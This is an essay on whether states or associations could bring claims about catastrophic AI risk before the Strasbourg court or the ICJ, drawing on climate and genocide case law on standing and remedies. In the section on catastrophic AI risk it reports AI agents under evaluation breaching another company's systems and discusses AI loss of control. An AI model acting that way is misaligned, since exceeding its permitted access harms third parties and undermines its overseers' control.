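# State Claims and Advisory Opinions as Ways to Bring AI Risk before International Courts

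## Why claims about future risk stall without a victim, and the two ways round

International courts decide whether states have broken international law. Some also take complaints from private people. The best known of these is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the main court of the United Nations, hears lawsuits only between states, but it also answers legal questions from UN bodies. Climate campaigners have tried both courts, and people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence might try them too, because the complaint would be similar. In both cases, a government lets companies on its territory create a danger to people everywhere, and someone wants judges to say that it must do more about that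 danger.

A private person who fears a future disaster will usually fail in a human rights court because she cannot show that it has harmed her. Two other routes do not require the claimant to have been harmed. A state can sue another state over an obligation owed to everyone, and an authorised body can ask a court for an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding answer to a legal question.

### Victim status and the bar on public-interest claims

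Article 34 of the European Convention lets people, groups and non-governmental organisations apply to the Strasbourg court if they claim to be victims of a violation. This condition, known as victim status, requires that the alleged violation affect the applicant personally and to a sufficient degree. It rules out the *actio popularis*, a claim that someone brings in the public interest without a personal stake in it. A citizen therefore cannot have the Court review a national law just because she thinks it contravenes the Convention.

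The European Court of Human Rights set these rules out at length in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), in which four older women and an association of older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Court's case law distinguishes direct victims, who have already been affected by the violation themselves, from indirect victims, who are mostly their next of kin. It also recognises two groups of potential victims. The first is people who must already change their conduct or risk prosecution because of a general law that has not yet been applied to them. The second is people who say that a violation will affect them in the future. Anyone complaining about a future AI disaster would have to claim to be in the second group, and the Court accepts such claims only in "highly exceptional circumstances". The applicant must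 produce reasonable and convincing evidence, beyond suspicion or conjecture, that a violation affecting him or her personally is likely.

So the test requires both likelihood and personal effect, and *KlimaSeniorinnen* shows that strong proof of likelihood does not make up for weak proof of personal effect. The judges accepted as fact that human-caused climate change exists and that it seriously threatens Convention rights, now and in the future. But nearly everyone faces some of the risk, and they worried that a rule admitting anyone with a legitimate interest in ending it would let virtually anybody sue. They also worried about opening the courts to people who want a different general policy, though they conceded that too strict a rule would leave courts unable to review even obvious government failures.

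The judges required individuals to show intense exposure to the adverse effects of climate change and a pressing need for individual protection because measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. They called this threshold "especially high", and the four women did not reach it. The women had data linking heatwaves to deaths among older women in Switzerland, and three of them had medical records describing their difficulties in hot weather. The judges agreed that older women are particularly susceptible, but they still wanted proof that each woman had a serious condition that ordinary adaptation measures could not relieve.

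The European Court of Human Rights' summary, *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, explains that the Convention gives people a right to effective protection by the state against serious harm from climate change. The four women, however, could not invoke that right.

The Court did, however, let their association sue on its members' behalf without showing that any single member would have qualified as a victim, and it found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. Such an association must exist lawfully, have the defence of people's human rights as a dedicated purpose, and genuinely represent people whom climate change specifically threatens. Some of the Court's reasons would also apply to an association of people worried about AI, notably the danger of irreversible harm and the weak political voice of those who will live with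 it longest. But the judges framed the test for climate change, and they relied on treaties in which states had already acknowledged the problem and promised to act. States have made no comparable commitments about catastrophic AI risk, so the argument by analogy is weaker.

*Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* (2026), an article in the *Maastricht Journal of European and Comparative Law*, objects to the burden on individuals, who may have no suitable association to act for them. It also argues that the outcome is paradoxical in light of the Court's case law. Earlier cases give that argument some support. In *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the Court accepted that Article 8 applied to people living near liquefied gas terminals because an accident could endanger them. A nearby hazard can therefore be enough to support a claim, but each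 person's claim is weaker when the hazard threatens the whole planet.

*Duarte Agostinho*, which the Court decided on the same day as the Swiss case, failed for reasons other than victim status. Six young Portuguese sued Portugal and 32 other states over present and future climate harm, and the judges unanimously declared the case inadmissible, as the European Court of Human Rights' press release *The Court has declared inadmissible the applications lodged against Portugal* (2024) records. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Other States*, the Court refused to extend the other states' responsibilities to people outside their territory, and it rejected the claim against Portugal because the applicants had not exhausted the remedies available there. The case still matters for worldwide dangers, because it shows that even an applicant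 who could prove personal harm would have trouble suing any state except her own. For AI, that leaves out most of the states that matter, and the United States and China are not parties to the Convention at all.

### Catastrophic AI risk, and why nobody can yet show harm from it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI systems cause death or damage on a very large scale, either because someone misuses them or because people lose control of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly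 or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

That review covers evidence from before December 2025 and judged that the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.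 According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), present evidence shows separate capabilities, but not systems that could already cause a full loss of control.

An applicant who brought a Strasbourg complaint on that record would need convincing evidence that the harm is likely, but scientists can mostly tell her only that they cannot exclude it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in malicious hands, as The Straits Times reported in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. That is a serious reason for a government to act, but rather poor evidence for a claimant who has to prove likelihood. She must also show that the harm will affect her in particular. The Swiss women could at least point to their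 age and to summers that had already happened, but it is hard to name any group with a comparable argument about a global loss of control. Hugging Face can point to a break-in as an injury, but suing over it would not make the company a victim of a larger catastrophe that has not occurred.

The Convention's rules on what states must do handle risk fairly well. In the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights restated that a state's duty to regulate a dangerous activity extends to the activity's inherent risks. An applicant also doesn't have to prove that the harm would not have happened but for the state's failure, only that reasonable measures had a real prospect of altering the outcome. But an individual without victim status cannot get the Court to apply these rules. Waiting until somebody has that status is a poor way to deal with this kind of danger, because in the worst scenarios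 the first undeniable victims appear too late for a judgment to help them.

### What the International Court of Justice can do

The ICJ works differently. Its 15 judges decide disputes between countries and give advisory opinions when certain UN bodies, including the General Assembly, request them, according to an April 2026 Associated Press report on the court's 80th anniversary.

A lawsuit between states at the ICJ is called a contentious case, and it ends in a binding judgment. Article 34 of the ICJ's Statute (unrelated to Article 34 of the European Convention) admits only states as parties, which excludes both individuals and AI companies. The claimant must accuse another state of breaching that state's own obligations, for instance by failing to supervise a dangerous developer. Claimants usually complain of injury to themselves, as the United Kingdom did in the court's first case, when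 it sued Albania over damage to its naval ships in the Corfu Channel. But The Gambia sued Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, which had not injured The Gambia itself.

An advisory opinion has no claimant or respondent. The court gave one on states' climate obligations in 2025 at the General Assembly's request. The General Assembly could also ask the court what international law requires of states that host dangerous AI development, but like any UN organ, it could not sue a state that does too little. A state can sue, but to get an opinion it has to persuade an authorised body to request one.

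### Standing, jurisdiction and merits

Discussions of these routes often conflate three questions. Standing concerns whether the person, association or state may bring the claim. Jurisdiction concerns whether the court has power over the parties and the subject. The merits concern whether the respondent's conduct breached the obligation.

The Swiss case keeps them apart quite well. The four women failed for want of standing. Their association had standing and won on the merits. Switzerland had accepted the Strasbourg court by joining the Convention, so the judges' power over it did not depend on any fresh consent. (*Duarte Agostinho* turned partly on "jurisdiction" in a narrower sense that belongs to the Convention, namely whether the people complaining come within the state's authority in the first place.)

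Consent is often the harder requirement to meet at the ICJ. All 193 UN member states belong to the court, but the Associated Press noted that not all of them automatically recognise its jurisdiction. A state can consent in advance, through a general declaration or a treaty clause, or it can agree to a particular case. Otherwise the judges cannot decide a claim against it, however grave the accusation. A request for an advisory opinion names no respondent, so the need for consent mostly disappears, but the opinion is not binding.

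A state owes some obligations to the international community as a whole (*erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all") and others to all the parties to a treaty in their common interest (*erga omnes partes*). If a duty to supervise dangerous AI development were of either kind, a small island state might have the right to complain of a breach even if it had suffered no harm. That right would not give a court jurisdiction over the case. The island state would still have to show that the other state had consented to the court's jurisdiction, and then prove what that state should have done about its AI developers and failed to do.

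## How a state that was not harmed can have standing

A state that was not harmed by a breach needs a rule that gives it the right to complain. The ICJ held in 1966 that Ethiopia and Liberia had no such right against South Africa, but in 2022 it held, by fifteen votes to one, that The Gambia had one against Myanmar. Only a handful of cases came between those two decisions, and a state that wanted to sue over a danger to the whole world would have to base its argument for standing largely on them.

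### South West Africa and Barcelona Traction

After the First World War the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave South Africa a mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia. South Africa brought apartheid to the territory and, after the League dissolved, refused to fulfil its duties under the mandate. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued in 1960. They relied on a clause of the mandate in which South Africa had agreed to go to court over "any dispute whatever" with another League member about the mandate's provisions.

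In 1962 the Court accepted this clause as a basis for jurisdiction. Four years later the judges split seven to seven on whether the two states had any right to complain, and the President, Percy Spender, used his casting vote to dismiss the case. His side reasoned that South Africa owed its duties towards the inhabitants to the League as a body. A member could sue over the few provisions that protected its own interests, such as the freedom of its missionaries to work in the territory, but it had no legal right or interest in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. Letting it sue over that would have meant accepting an *actio popularis*, which these judges thought international law did not recognise.

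Judge Philip Jessup dissented. He agreed that there was no general *actio popularis*, but he pointed out that international law did let states sue in some established situations without any injury or interest of their own. Kress (2022), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, quotes this passage with approval, and it is close to where the Court later ended up. (Claus Kress was a judge ad hoc in the Myanmar case, a temporary judge whom a party may choose when nobody of its nationality sits on the bench. Myanmar chose him, and he voted for The Gambia.)

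UN members severely criticised the 1966 judgment, and the General Assembly put the territory under the UN's direct responsibility. Judge Xue Hanqin, who cast the only vote against The Gambia's standing, recounts this history in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Xue* (2022) as a warning that questions of standing need great care when the interests of the whole international community are at stake. She regards the Court's next important statement on standing as largely an attempt to correct the 1966 judgment.

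In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), Belgium sued Spain at the International Court of Justice over the losses of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. Belgium lost because the company's claim was Canada's to bring. In its judgment, the Court distinguished the duties that a state owes to another state, such as those on the treatment of the other state's nationals, from obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to the international community as a whole. The Court said that because the rights these obligations protect are so important, "all States can be held to have a legal interest in their protection". Its examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

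Lawyers have quoted this passage ever since, but it did not settle who may sue. Xue notes that the judges did not decide whether such a legal interest is enough on its own for a state to start a case. Later in the judgment, they wrote that worldwide human rights treaties do not enable states to protect victims regardless of the victims' nationality. Kress finds that sentence badly worded. He reads it as being about the limited access to courts under some of those treaties, because a wider reading would be hard to reconcile with what the judges had just written about basic human rights.

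### Injured and non-injured states

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed this problem in its 2001 articles on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts (the responsibility articles). Courts treat many of these articles as statements of existing law, although the articles are not a treaty.

Under Article 42, a state is injured if another state breaks an obligation owed to it individually. If the obligation is owed to a group of states or to the whole international community, a member of that group is injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of all the other states to which the obligation is owed. Pollution of the high seas that washes up on one country's beaches specially affects that country. A secret weapons programme by one party to a disarmament treaty changes the position of all the others, because each of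 them disarmed on the understanding that everybody would.

Under Article 48(1), a state that was not injured may invoke another state's responsibility, which means making a formal claim, for example that the breach must stop. It may do so if the obligation breached protects a collective interest of a group of states to which both belong, or if it is owed to the international community as a whole. Article 48 does not mention the ICJ, and Myanmar later tried to use that omission.

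The Gambia was a non-injured state in this scheme, but it objected to the label, arguing that a breach of an obligation owed to all parties necessarily injures all of them. Kress traces the same idea to the scholar Brigitte Stern, who found it curious that a state could be owed an obligation and not be injured by its breach. The ICJ has avoided this argument by asking instead whether the claimant has a "legal interest", which can be an interest it shares with all the other parties.

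### Belgium v. Senegal and the whaling case

Hissène Habré, the former President of Chad, was living in Senegal when people began to bring torture complaints against him in Belgian courts. A Belgian investigating judge issued an international warrant for his arrest in 2005, and Belgium asked Senegal to extradite him. Under the UN Convention against Torture, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must submit the case for prosecution if it does not extradite. Senegal had done neither, so Belgium took it to the ICJ.

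Belgium claimed standing both as a party to the Convention and because its own proceedings against Habré gave it a special interest. In 2012 the judges accepted the first claim and did not decide the second. They reasoned that all parties to the Convention have a common interest in preventing torture and in making sure that torturers do not escape punishment. The duties to investigate and prosecute apply wherever the torture happened and whatever the nationality of the suspect or the victims. Each party therefore owes these duties to all the others, and each has an interest in compliance in every case. The judges added that if a claimant needed a special interest, in many cases no state could sue.

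Xue, who also dissented in that case, thinks it was a poor basis for a general rule. In her view, Belgium was specially affected anyway, because it had started criminal proceedings and asked for extradition. She sees the real issue as whether Belgium could still make its request after changing its own laws on universal jurisdiction (the power to try crimes committed abroad by and against foreigners). She has a point about the facts, because Belgium had much more of a stake of its own than The Gambia would. But the judges based their decision on the common interest and expressly left Belgium's special interest aside, so it is hard to dismiss the rule as a passing remark.

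The Court's main environmental example is *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Australia sued Japan over whaling in the Southern Ocean that Japan defended as scientific research. When a judge asked what injury Australia had suffered, Australia replied that it was acting for an interest it shared with every other party to the 1946 whaling convention. The Court found that Japan's whaling permits broke the convention. Japan did not contest Australia's standing, and the judges did not discuss it. The case is therefore a weak precedent on standing, though it is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect something that belongs to no particular state.

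### The Gambia's case against Myanmar

The Gambia sued Myanmar on 11 November 2019. It alleged genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim group, in military "clearance operations" that began in October 2016 and grew much larger from August 2017. The Gambia is in West Africa and claimed no connection with these events. Both states were parties to the 1948 Genocide Convention. Its Article IX is a compromissory clause, which sends disputes about the treaty to a court, and neither state had excluded it by a reservation when it joined.

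Myanmar objected that only a state adversely affected by a breach could sue. The International Court of Justice rejected this in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2022), its judgment on Myanmar's preliminary objections. The judgment contains the clearest version so far of the test for standing to enforce treaty obligations.

The reasoning starts from a 1951 advisory opinion, in which the Court described the Genocide Convention as a treaty adopted for a purely humanitarian purpose. The parties to such a treaty "do not have any interests of their own", only a common interest in achieving its purpose, so one cannot speak of advantages or disadvantages to individual states. The judges inferred from this, as they had in *Belgium v. Senegal*, that each party owes the relevant obligations to all the others, which makes them obligations *erga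 omnes partes*. Any party may therefore invoke a breach, including by starting a case at the ICJ, without showing a special interest.

Myanmar accepted for the sake of argument that a non-injured state might invoke another state's responsibility, but argued that this would not entitle it to bring a lawsuit. The judges found no legal basis for that distinction. They repeated the practical reason from 2012, that otherwise there would often be no state able to make a claim.

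The victims' nationality did not matter either. A state that sues through diplomatic protection must show that the people harmed are its citizens. The International Court of Justice treated The Gambia's right to sue as separate, arising from the common interest of all parties to the Convention. The judges also observed that victims of genocide are often nationals of the accused state. The Gambia had gone further, arguing that a nationality rule would leave the Convention without practical effect. That seems right for most genocides, because the accused state would be the only one with standing.

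How far does the test reach beyond genocide and torture? Kress offers some limits that the judges did not need to work out:

- The common interest has to be more than the interest all parties have in keeping a treaty regime alive. The rules on diplomatic relations are in a multilateral treaty, for example, but in practice they operate between pairs of states.
- A treaty can serve a common interest and still contain some obligations that are so peripheral to it that a party does not owe them to all the others. (He would be very cautious about finding any in the Genocide Convention.)
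- States can write a treaty so as to keep its common interest out of court, but judges should not presume that they did. Unless the text indicates otherwise, every party has standing.

The Gambia also had to show that a dispute existed when it filed, and Myanmar argued that none did. The judges looked at what both governments had told the General Assembly in 2018 and 2019. They also looked at a diplomatic note that The Gambia sent on 11 October 2019, exactly a month before it sued, setting out its position in legal terms. Myanmar never replied to the note, and the judges inferred from its silence that it rejected the claims. The requirement to show a dispute is modest, but a state with no other connection to a breach will usually have to complain first to create the evidence.

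### Bangladesh

Bangladesh borders Myanmar and received many Rohingya refugees, so of all the states other than Myanmar, it had the strongest claim to be specially affected. But it had made a reservation to Article IX and so could not bring the case. Myanmar argued that this also barred The Gambia, because a non-injured state's right to bring a case depended on the right of the specially affected state, which should be free to choose how to deal with the breach.

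The International Court of Justice held that the influx of refugees did not affect the right of all the other parties to assert the common interest, so it saw no need to examine Bangladesh's reservation.

Kress thought that this was correct but too condensed, and he gave two fuller reasons. He doubted that Bangladesh was specially affected in the legal sense at all. According to the International Law Commission, that depends on the purpose of the obligation, and the purpose of banning genocide is to protect human groups. Sparing neighbouring states the cost of refugees is a different aim. (He left open whether Bangladesh could recover those costs under some other rule.)

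His other reason would hold even if Bangladesh did have a special interest. Some obligations protect the community by protecting a particular state. The ban on the use of force is an example, because a breach always has at least one victim state, and one can reasonably ask whether that state may settle the matter for everyone. The ban on genocide protects the group directly. The community's interest in the group's survival does not depend on protecting any particular state, so no state can waive it.

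This second argument matters for worldwide dangers because some states will often be more exposed than others, and the more exposed states may have political reasons to keep quiet. If the obligation protects people everywhere, their silence should not prevent a less exposed state from suing. The respondent would have a better argument if the obligation mainly protected neighbouring states from cross-border damage.

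### Obligations to everyone and obligations to treaty parties

In principle, any state may complain of a breach of an obligation *erga omnes*. If the obligation is only *erga omnes partes*, the complaint must come from another party to the treaty. The same conduct can breach both kinds of obligation. Genocide does, because the Genocide Convention forbids it and so does customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice.

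Nearly all the case law on standing concerns the treaty version, obligations *erga omnes partes*. This includes the rulings of 2012 and 2022 and Australia's claim about whales, in which its standing was not challenged. The judges have often referred to obligations *erga omnes* since 1970, but Xue lists several of those cases and finds that none of them dealt with how such obligations relate to standing. In the Bosnian genocide case (2007), for example, the judges noted that Bosnia's standing might be in question for acts against non-Serbs outside its own territory. They then found that the evidence did not support the allegations, and did not decide the legal question.

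The main reason is probably consent. A treaty can supply both the obligation and the court's jurisdiction, as the Genocide Convention does through Article IX. Customary law has no compromissory clauses, so a state that relies on custom alone needs another form of consent, usually a general declaration from each side, known as an optional clause declaration. Australia and Japan had both made one, which is how the whaling case reached the Court although the whaling convention has no compromissory clause. The Court held in *East Timor* (1995) that the *erga omnes* character of a norm and consent to jurisdiction are separate matters. A claim based on custom therefore tends to fail for lack of jurisdiction before the Court considers standing.

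Non-injured states may still have standing under custom. Article 48(1) covers both kinds of obligation, and the reasons the judges gave in 2022 would mostly apply to custom too. If every state has a legal interest in compliance, it would be odd to require a special interest as well. But the Court has not yet recognized a non-injured state's standing under custom in a lawsuit. Its 2025 climate opinion described some customary duties as *erga omnes*, but nobody's standing was at issue there. Because there is no suitable treaty, a claim about catastrophic AI risk might well have to rely on custom for standing.

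### Judge Xue's objections

Xue does not deny that the parties to the Genocide Convention have a common interest, but she objects that the Court turned this interest into a right to sue that the parties never agreed to.

Xue bases much of her argument on the drafting of Article IX of the Genocide Convention in 1948. Belgium and the United Kingdom had proposed that "any of the High Contracting Parties" could bring disputes to the Court. India feared that an "unfriendly State" could then make vague accusations of genocide, so it proposed "any of the parties to the dispute" instead. Luxembourg remarked that only a party concerned in a case should be able to bring it. The drafters adopted India's wording. Xue contrasts it with the broader Article 33 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which any party may refer any alleged breach by another party to the Strasbourg court.

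The Gambia argued that the negotiators had seen India's change as merely editorial. The judges relied on the text. They read the clause as allowing only a party to a dispute to file a case, without determining which parties can have a dispute.

Xue is probably right about the history, since India was plainly worried about more than style. But the same history supports a restriction that she does not defend. Several states in 1948 thought that the clause should cover only harm by one state to the nationals of another, and the United States threatened to make reservations if it went further. Under that restriction, nobody could sue a state for destroying a minority among its own people. The Court has since held that Article IX covers all forms of state responsibility for genocide, and Xue accepts this as a development of the law. It is not obvious why what states intended in 1948 should still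 determine who may sue if it no longer limits the claims they can bring.

When a treaty does not specify whether every party has standing to sue over a breach, a lot depends on what one presumes. For Xue, the parties must expressly provide for such general standing, because a state is not bound without its consent. Otherwise the claimant needs a territorial, national or other link with the alleged acts. Kress presumes that every party has standing, because the international community has few institutions that could go to court for it, and if individual states cannot protect the common interest there, often nobody will. His presumption fits the purpose of a treaty like the Genocide Convention better. It also means that a government has to reread the court clauses in its older treaties, because more states could bring claims under them.

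Xue has a stronger reply to the practical argument that nobody could sue if a special interest were required. When she wrote, sixteen states had reservations to Article IX, and the Court had upheld such reservations. No party can sue those states, however grave the breach, yet nobody claims that this defeats the Convention's purpose. Xue is right that the absence of a possible claimant cannot by itself prove that The Gambia had standing, but it can still support standing alongside other arguments. A state that makes a reservation to Article IX has also openly refused the Court's jurisdiction, whereas Myanmar had made reservations to two other articles but not to that one. Kress adds that allowing reservations is compatible with owing the obligation to all parties, because a reservation only keeps a state's own breaches out of the Court.

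The objection that should most worry people who hope for new treaties is that states will respond by avoiding the Court's jurisdiction. The parties to many treaties on human rights, disarmament and the environment share a common interest, and Xue expects the Court's reasoning to let any of them sue under those treaties too. She predicts that states will protect themselves with more reservations. A government negotiating a treaty on a sensitive technology could go further and refuse a court clause altogether. The Court's answer to Myanmar does not resolve this problem, because a state is entitled to refuse. Kress is fairly relaxed about it, and suggests that the need for consent may be part of how the system balances common interests against the risk of too much litigation.

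Another problem is that a judgment binds only the parties to the case, under Article 59 of the Court's Statute. If Myanmar defeated The Gambia, another party to the Convention could in theory sue Myanmar again on the same facts. Kress concedes that the Court's procedures date from a time of two-sided disputes and may need adjusting. He adds that Roman law seems to have prevented a second citizen from bringing the same public-interest action. The ICJ has no settled equivalent, so this objection remains partly unanswered, though no state has yet tried to bring such a second suit.

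### Proxies and selective claimants

Myanmar also argued that The Gambia was a front for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a body of 57 states. The OIC had endorsed the plan to bring the case and was paying for the lawyers, and The Gambia's own counsel had said in a press release that the OIC had appointed The Gambia to sue on its behalf. Only states can be parties before the ICJ, so Myanmar argued that the OIC, as the real claimant, could not bring the case.

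The Gambia replied that the decision came from the highest levels of its own government and that the OIC had no power to instruct it. The International Court of Justice unanimously rejected the objection because The Gambia had sued in its own name over its own rights as a party to the Convention. The court did not need to establish who had persuaded whom to bring the case. A state may accept a proposal, money and political support from an organisation it belongs to and still be the claimant.

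Even Xue voted to reject the objection, although she thought the evidence showed that the OIC had tasked The Gambia with the case. She was concerned about fairness to the respondent. If an organisation stands behind a claimant, judges from its other member states may be on the bench, and the ICJ's rules do not deal with that. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which unlike the ICJ admits some organisations, allows its president to ask judges to withdraw when two or more come from an organisation's member states.

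The news article *ICJ admits genocide case against Myanmar* counts at least four ICJ judges from OIC states. It also says that China, Xue's own country, was one of the few to maintain relations with Myanmar's military government, and that ICJ judges' positions quite often reflect those of their home countries. The four votes made no difference to standing, since the result without them would have been eleven to one. A closer vote would make the complaint much more serious.

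A broader objection is that if any party can sue, governments will pursue their rivals and spare their friends, which is roughly what India feared in 1948. The Court's answer, taken from a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, is that judges cannot concern themselves with the political motives behind a lawsuit. That is a good reason to hear the case, but it does not make states more even-handed in choosing whom to sue, and probably no rule of standing could. Requiring a special interest would leave the choice to injured states, which also have friends and rivals, and would leave many breaches with no claimant.

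Myanmar warned of an unmanageable flood of cases, but it also told the judges that in the 71 years since the Genocide Convention entered into force, no state had tried to sue over a breach that did not affect itself or its nationals. Myanmar inferred that states did not believe they had the right. Kress thought political restraint was a likelier explanation, at least in part. Such litigation is expensive and likely to strain relations with the respondent, and the government that brings it can expect little benefit for itself.

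### The cases that followed

That restraint has weakened somewhat since The Gambia filed. In June 2023 Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria under the Convention against Torture over its treatment of detainees and others. That November the judges provisionally accepted the two states' standing and ordered Syria to prevent torture. South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention in December 2023 over Israel's conduct in Gaza. Israel did not challenge South Africa's standing at the first hearing, and in January 2024 the judges accepted it provisionally, citing the Myanmar case.

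Xue voted with the majority on South Africa's request. In a declaration, she wrote that this was the type of case in which the Court should let a party sue over obligations owed to all parties. That position is hard to reconcile with the link she had required The Gambia to show eighteen months earlier.

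## What a state can win on behalf of others

The Gambia's lawsuit has now gone from a request for interim orders to a judgment on the merits, so it is the best available guide to what a non-injured state can get once it has standing. Article 48(2) of the responsibility articles lets such a state demand that the breach stop and that the wrongdoer give assurances and guarantees of non-repetition. The state can also demand reparation, but only in the interest of an injured state or of the beneficiaries of the obligation, who in a genocide case are the members of the targeted group. The Gambia asked for all of this on behalf of the Rohingya, and for a declaration that Myanmar had broken the Genocide Convention.

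### Provisional measures

A case at the ICJ can take years, so the Court can order provisional measures, which are binding and protect the rights in dispute until the judgment. The ICJ (2020) listed the conditions in a press release on the Myanmar case. The treaty clause or other basis the claimant relies on must appear at first sight to give the Court jurisdiction. The rights the claimant wants to protect must be plausible, and the measures must be linked to them. There must also be a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before the final decision. The claimant does not yet have to prove that the respondent has broken the law.

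The Gambia requested provisional measures on the day it sued Myanmar in November 2019. A month later Aung San Suu Kyi, who then led Myanmar's civilian government, went to The Hague to oppose them. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020), the ICJ ordered provisional measures on 23 January. All 17 judges supported the order, including Judge Xue, who dissented on The Gambia's standing two years later.

The judges found the rights plausible because the Genocide Convention protects ethnic and religious groups and the Rohingya appeared to be one, according to the law firm Fietta's *ICJ indicates provisional measures in The Gambia v Myanmar*. As evidence of the risk of irreparable prejudice, they cited reports by the UN's Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar about what the Rohingya had already suffered. A group with a documented history of attacks can therefore show such a risk more easily than people who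 fear something that has never happened.

The Court ordered Myanmar to take "all measures within its power" to prevent acts of genocide against the Rohingya on its territory, and to ensure that its military and any irregular units under its influence committed none. Myanmar also had to preserve evidence and report to the Court, with the first report due within four months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide*. The judges did not grant The Gambia's request that Myanmar give UN investigators access.

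For a state acting on behalf of others, provisional measures are probably the most useful remedy, because they come early and the Court grants them on evidence of risk. The Gambia got its order after 73 days, then waited almost seven years for the judgment. But the Court can do little to make a government obey in the meantime. The judges reviewed Myanmar's compliance only in the final judgment. They found that it had breached the order to preserve evidence, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar* from the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence of crimes there. Such a late finding cannot restore any evidence lost during the case.

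### A declaration of breach and the proof it takes

A successful claimant gets at least a declaration that the respondent broke the law. Opinio Juris' *The Rohingya Genocide Case* (2019) notes that Ethiopia and Liberia asked for only that in their South West Africa case. Even a declaration is hard to get in a genocide case because of what the claimant has to prove.

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, decided on 19 November 2026, the ICJ found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. The court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide. Nearly a hundred of the judgment's 646 paragraphs deal with intent.

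*ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), by the law firm Aceris Law, summarizes the findings. About 815,000 Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine State before the "clearance operations", and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. The judges thought the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths. They found three of the acts the Convention lists: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births. The Gambia failed to prove a fourth, deliberately inflicting destructive living conditions. It also lost its claim that Myanmar had publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. It won its claims that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by people acting alongside its forces, to punish the crime, and to pass the necessary laws.

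Allegations of genocide require "fully conclusive" evidence. The hardest element to prove is the intent to destroy the group, in whole or in part, because governments seldom announce it and judges usually have to infer it from conduct. They may do so only if genocidal intent is the only reasonable inference from the evidence. For the duties to prevent and punish genocide, the Court asks for somewhat less, namely a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. That lower standard matters for other kinds of danger, where the complaint is more likely to be that a government failed to restrain someone else. (Whether a state can breach a duty of prevention before any harm occurs is a separate question.)

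Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes how the majority found genocidal intent. The judges considered the evidence as a whole, including long-standing discrimination, military-sponsored hate speech, earlier operations against the Rohingya, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the burning of villages and resettlement of the land. Some of this conduct is not genocide in itself, but the majority thought it showed the purpose of the killings and other acts listed in the Genocide Convention. Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents, and that the evidence fitted forcible displacement or collective punishment at least as well as genocide. The majority replied that none of these explanations reasonably accounted for all the evidence, and that an army can pursue a security objective and intend to destroy a group at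 the same time.

Six judges dissented from this finding. Vice-President Sebutinde and Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte wrote a joint opinion with Kress, who evidently still thought The Gambia had the right to sue but had not proved its main accusation. The dissenters argued that the majority had diluted the standard of proof by accumulating contextual material, and had failed to exclude other reasonable inferences. They also argued that the UN investigators' reports, even if accepted in full, did not conclusively establish genocidal intent.

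The legal scholar Mark Klamberg writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026) that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. All the judges accepted that but split over which inferences the evidence allowed. Marko Milanovic's first assessment, *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), appeared on the day of the judgment on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. He thought the majority had kept the wording of the Court's earlier tests but become more flexible about evidence. The Court relied mainly on UN fact-finders, whereas in the earlier genocide cases that Bosnia and Croatia brought against Serbia, it could build on the judgments of a criminal tribunal.

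In *Gambia v. Myanmar*, Cohen and Shany (2026) worry that the new approach makes it difficult to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The worry is reasonable, because a campaign to drive a group out would also leave evidence of discrimination, displacement and burned villages. It is also awkward to call an inference the only reasonable one when six of fifteen judges disagree. But considering each piece of evidence separately would make intent almost impossible to prove against a government that never writes it down. Milanovic himself thinks reasonable people can differ on the question. The finding binds Myanmar despite the split, but future respondents, including Israel in the case over Gaza, will quote the dissent.

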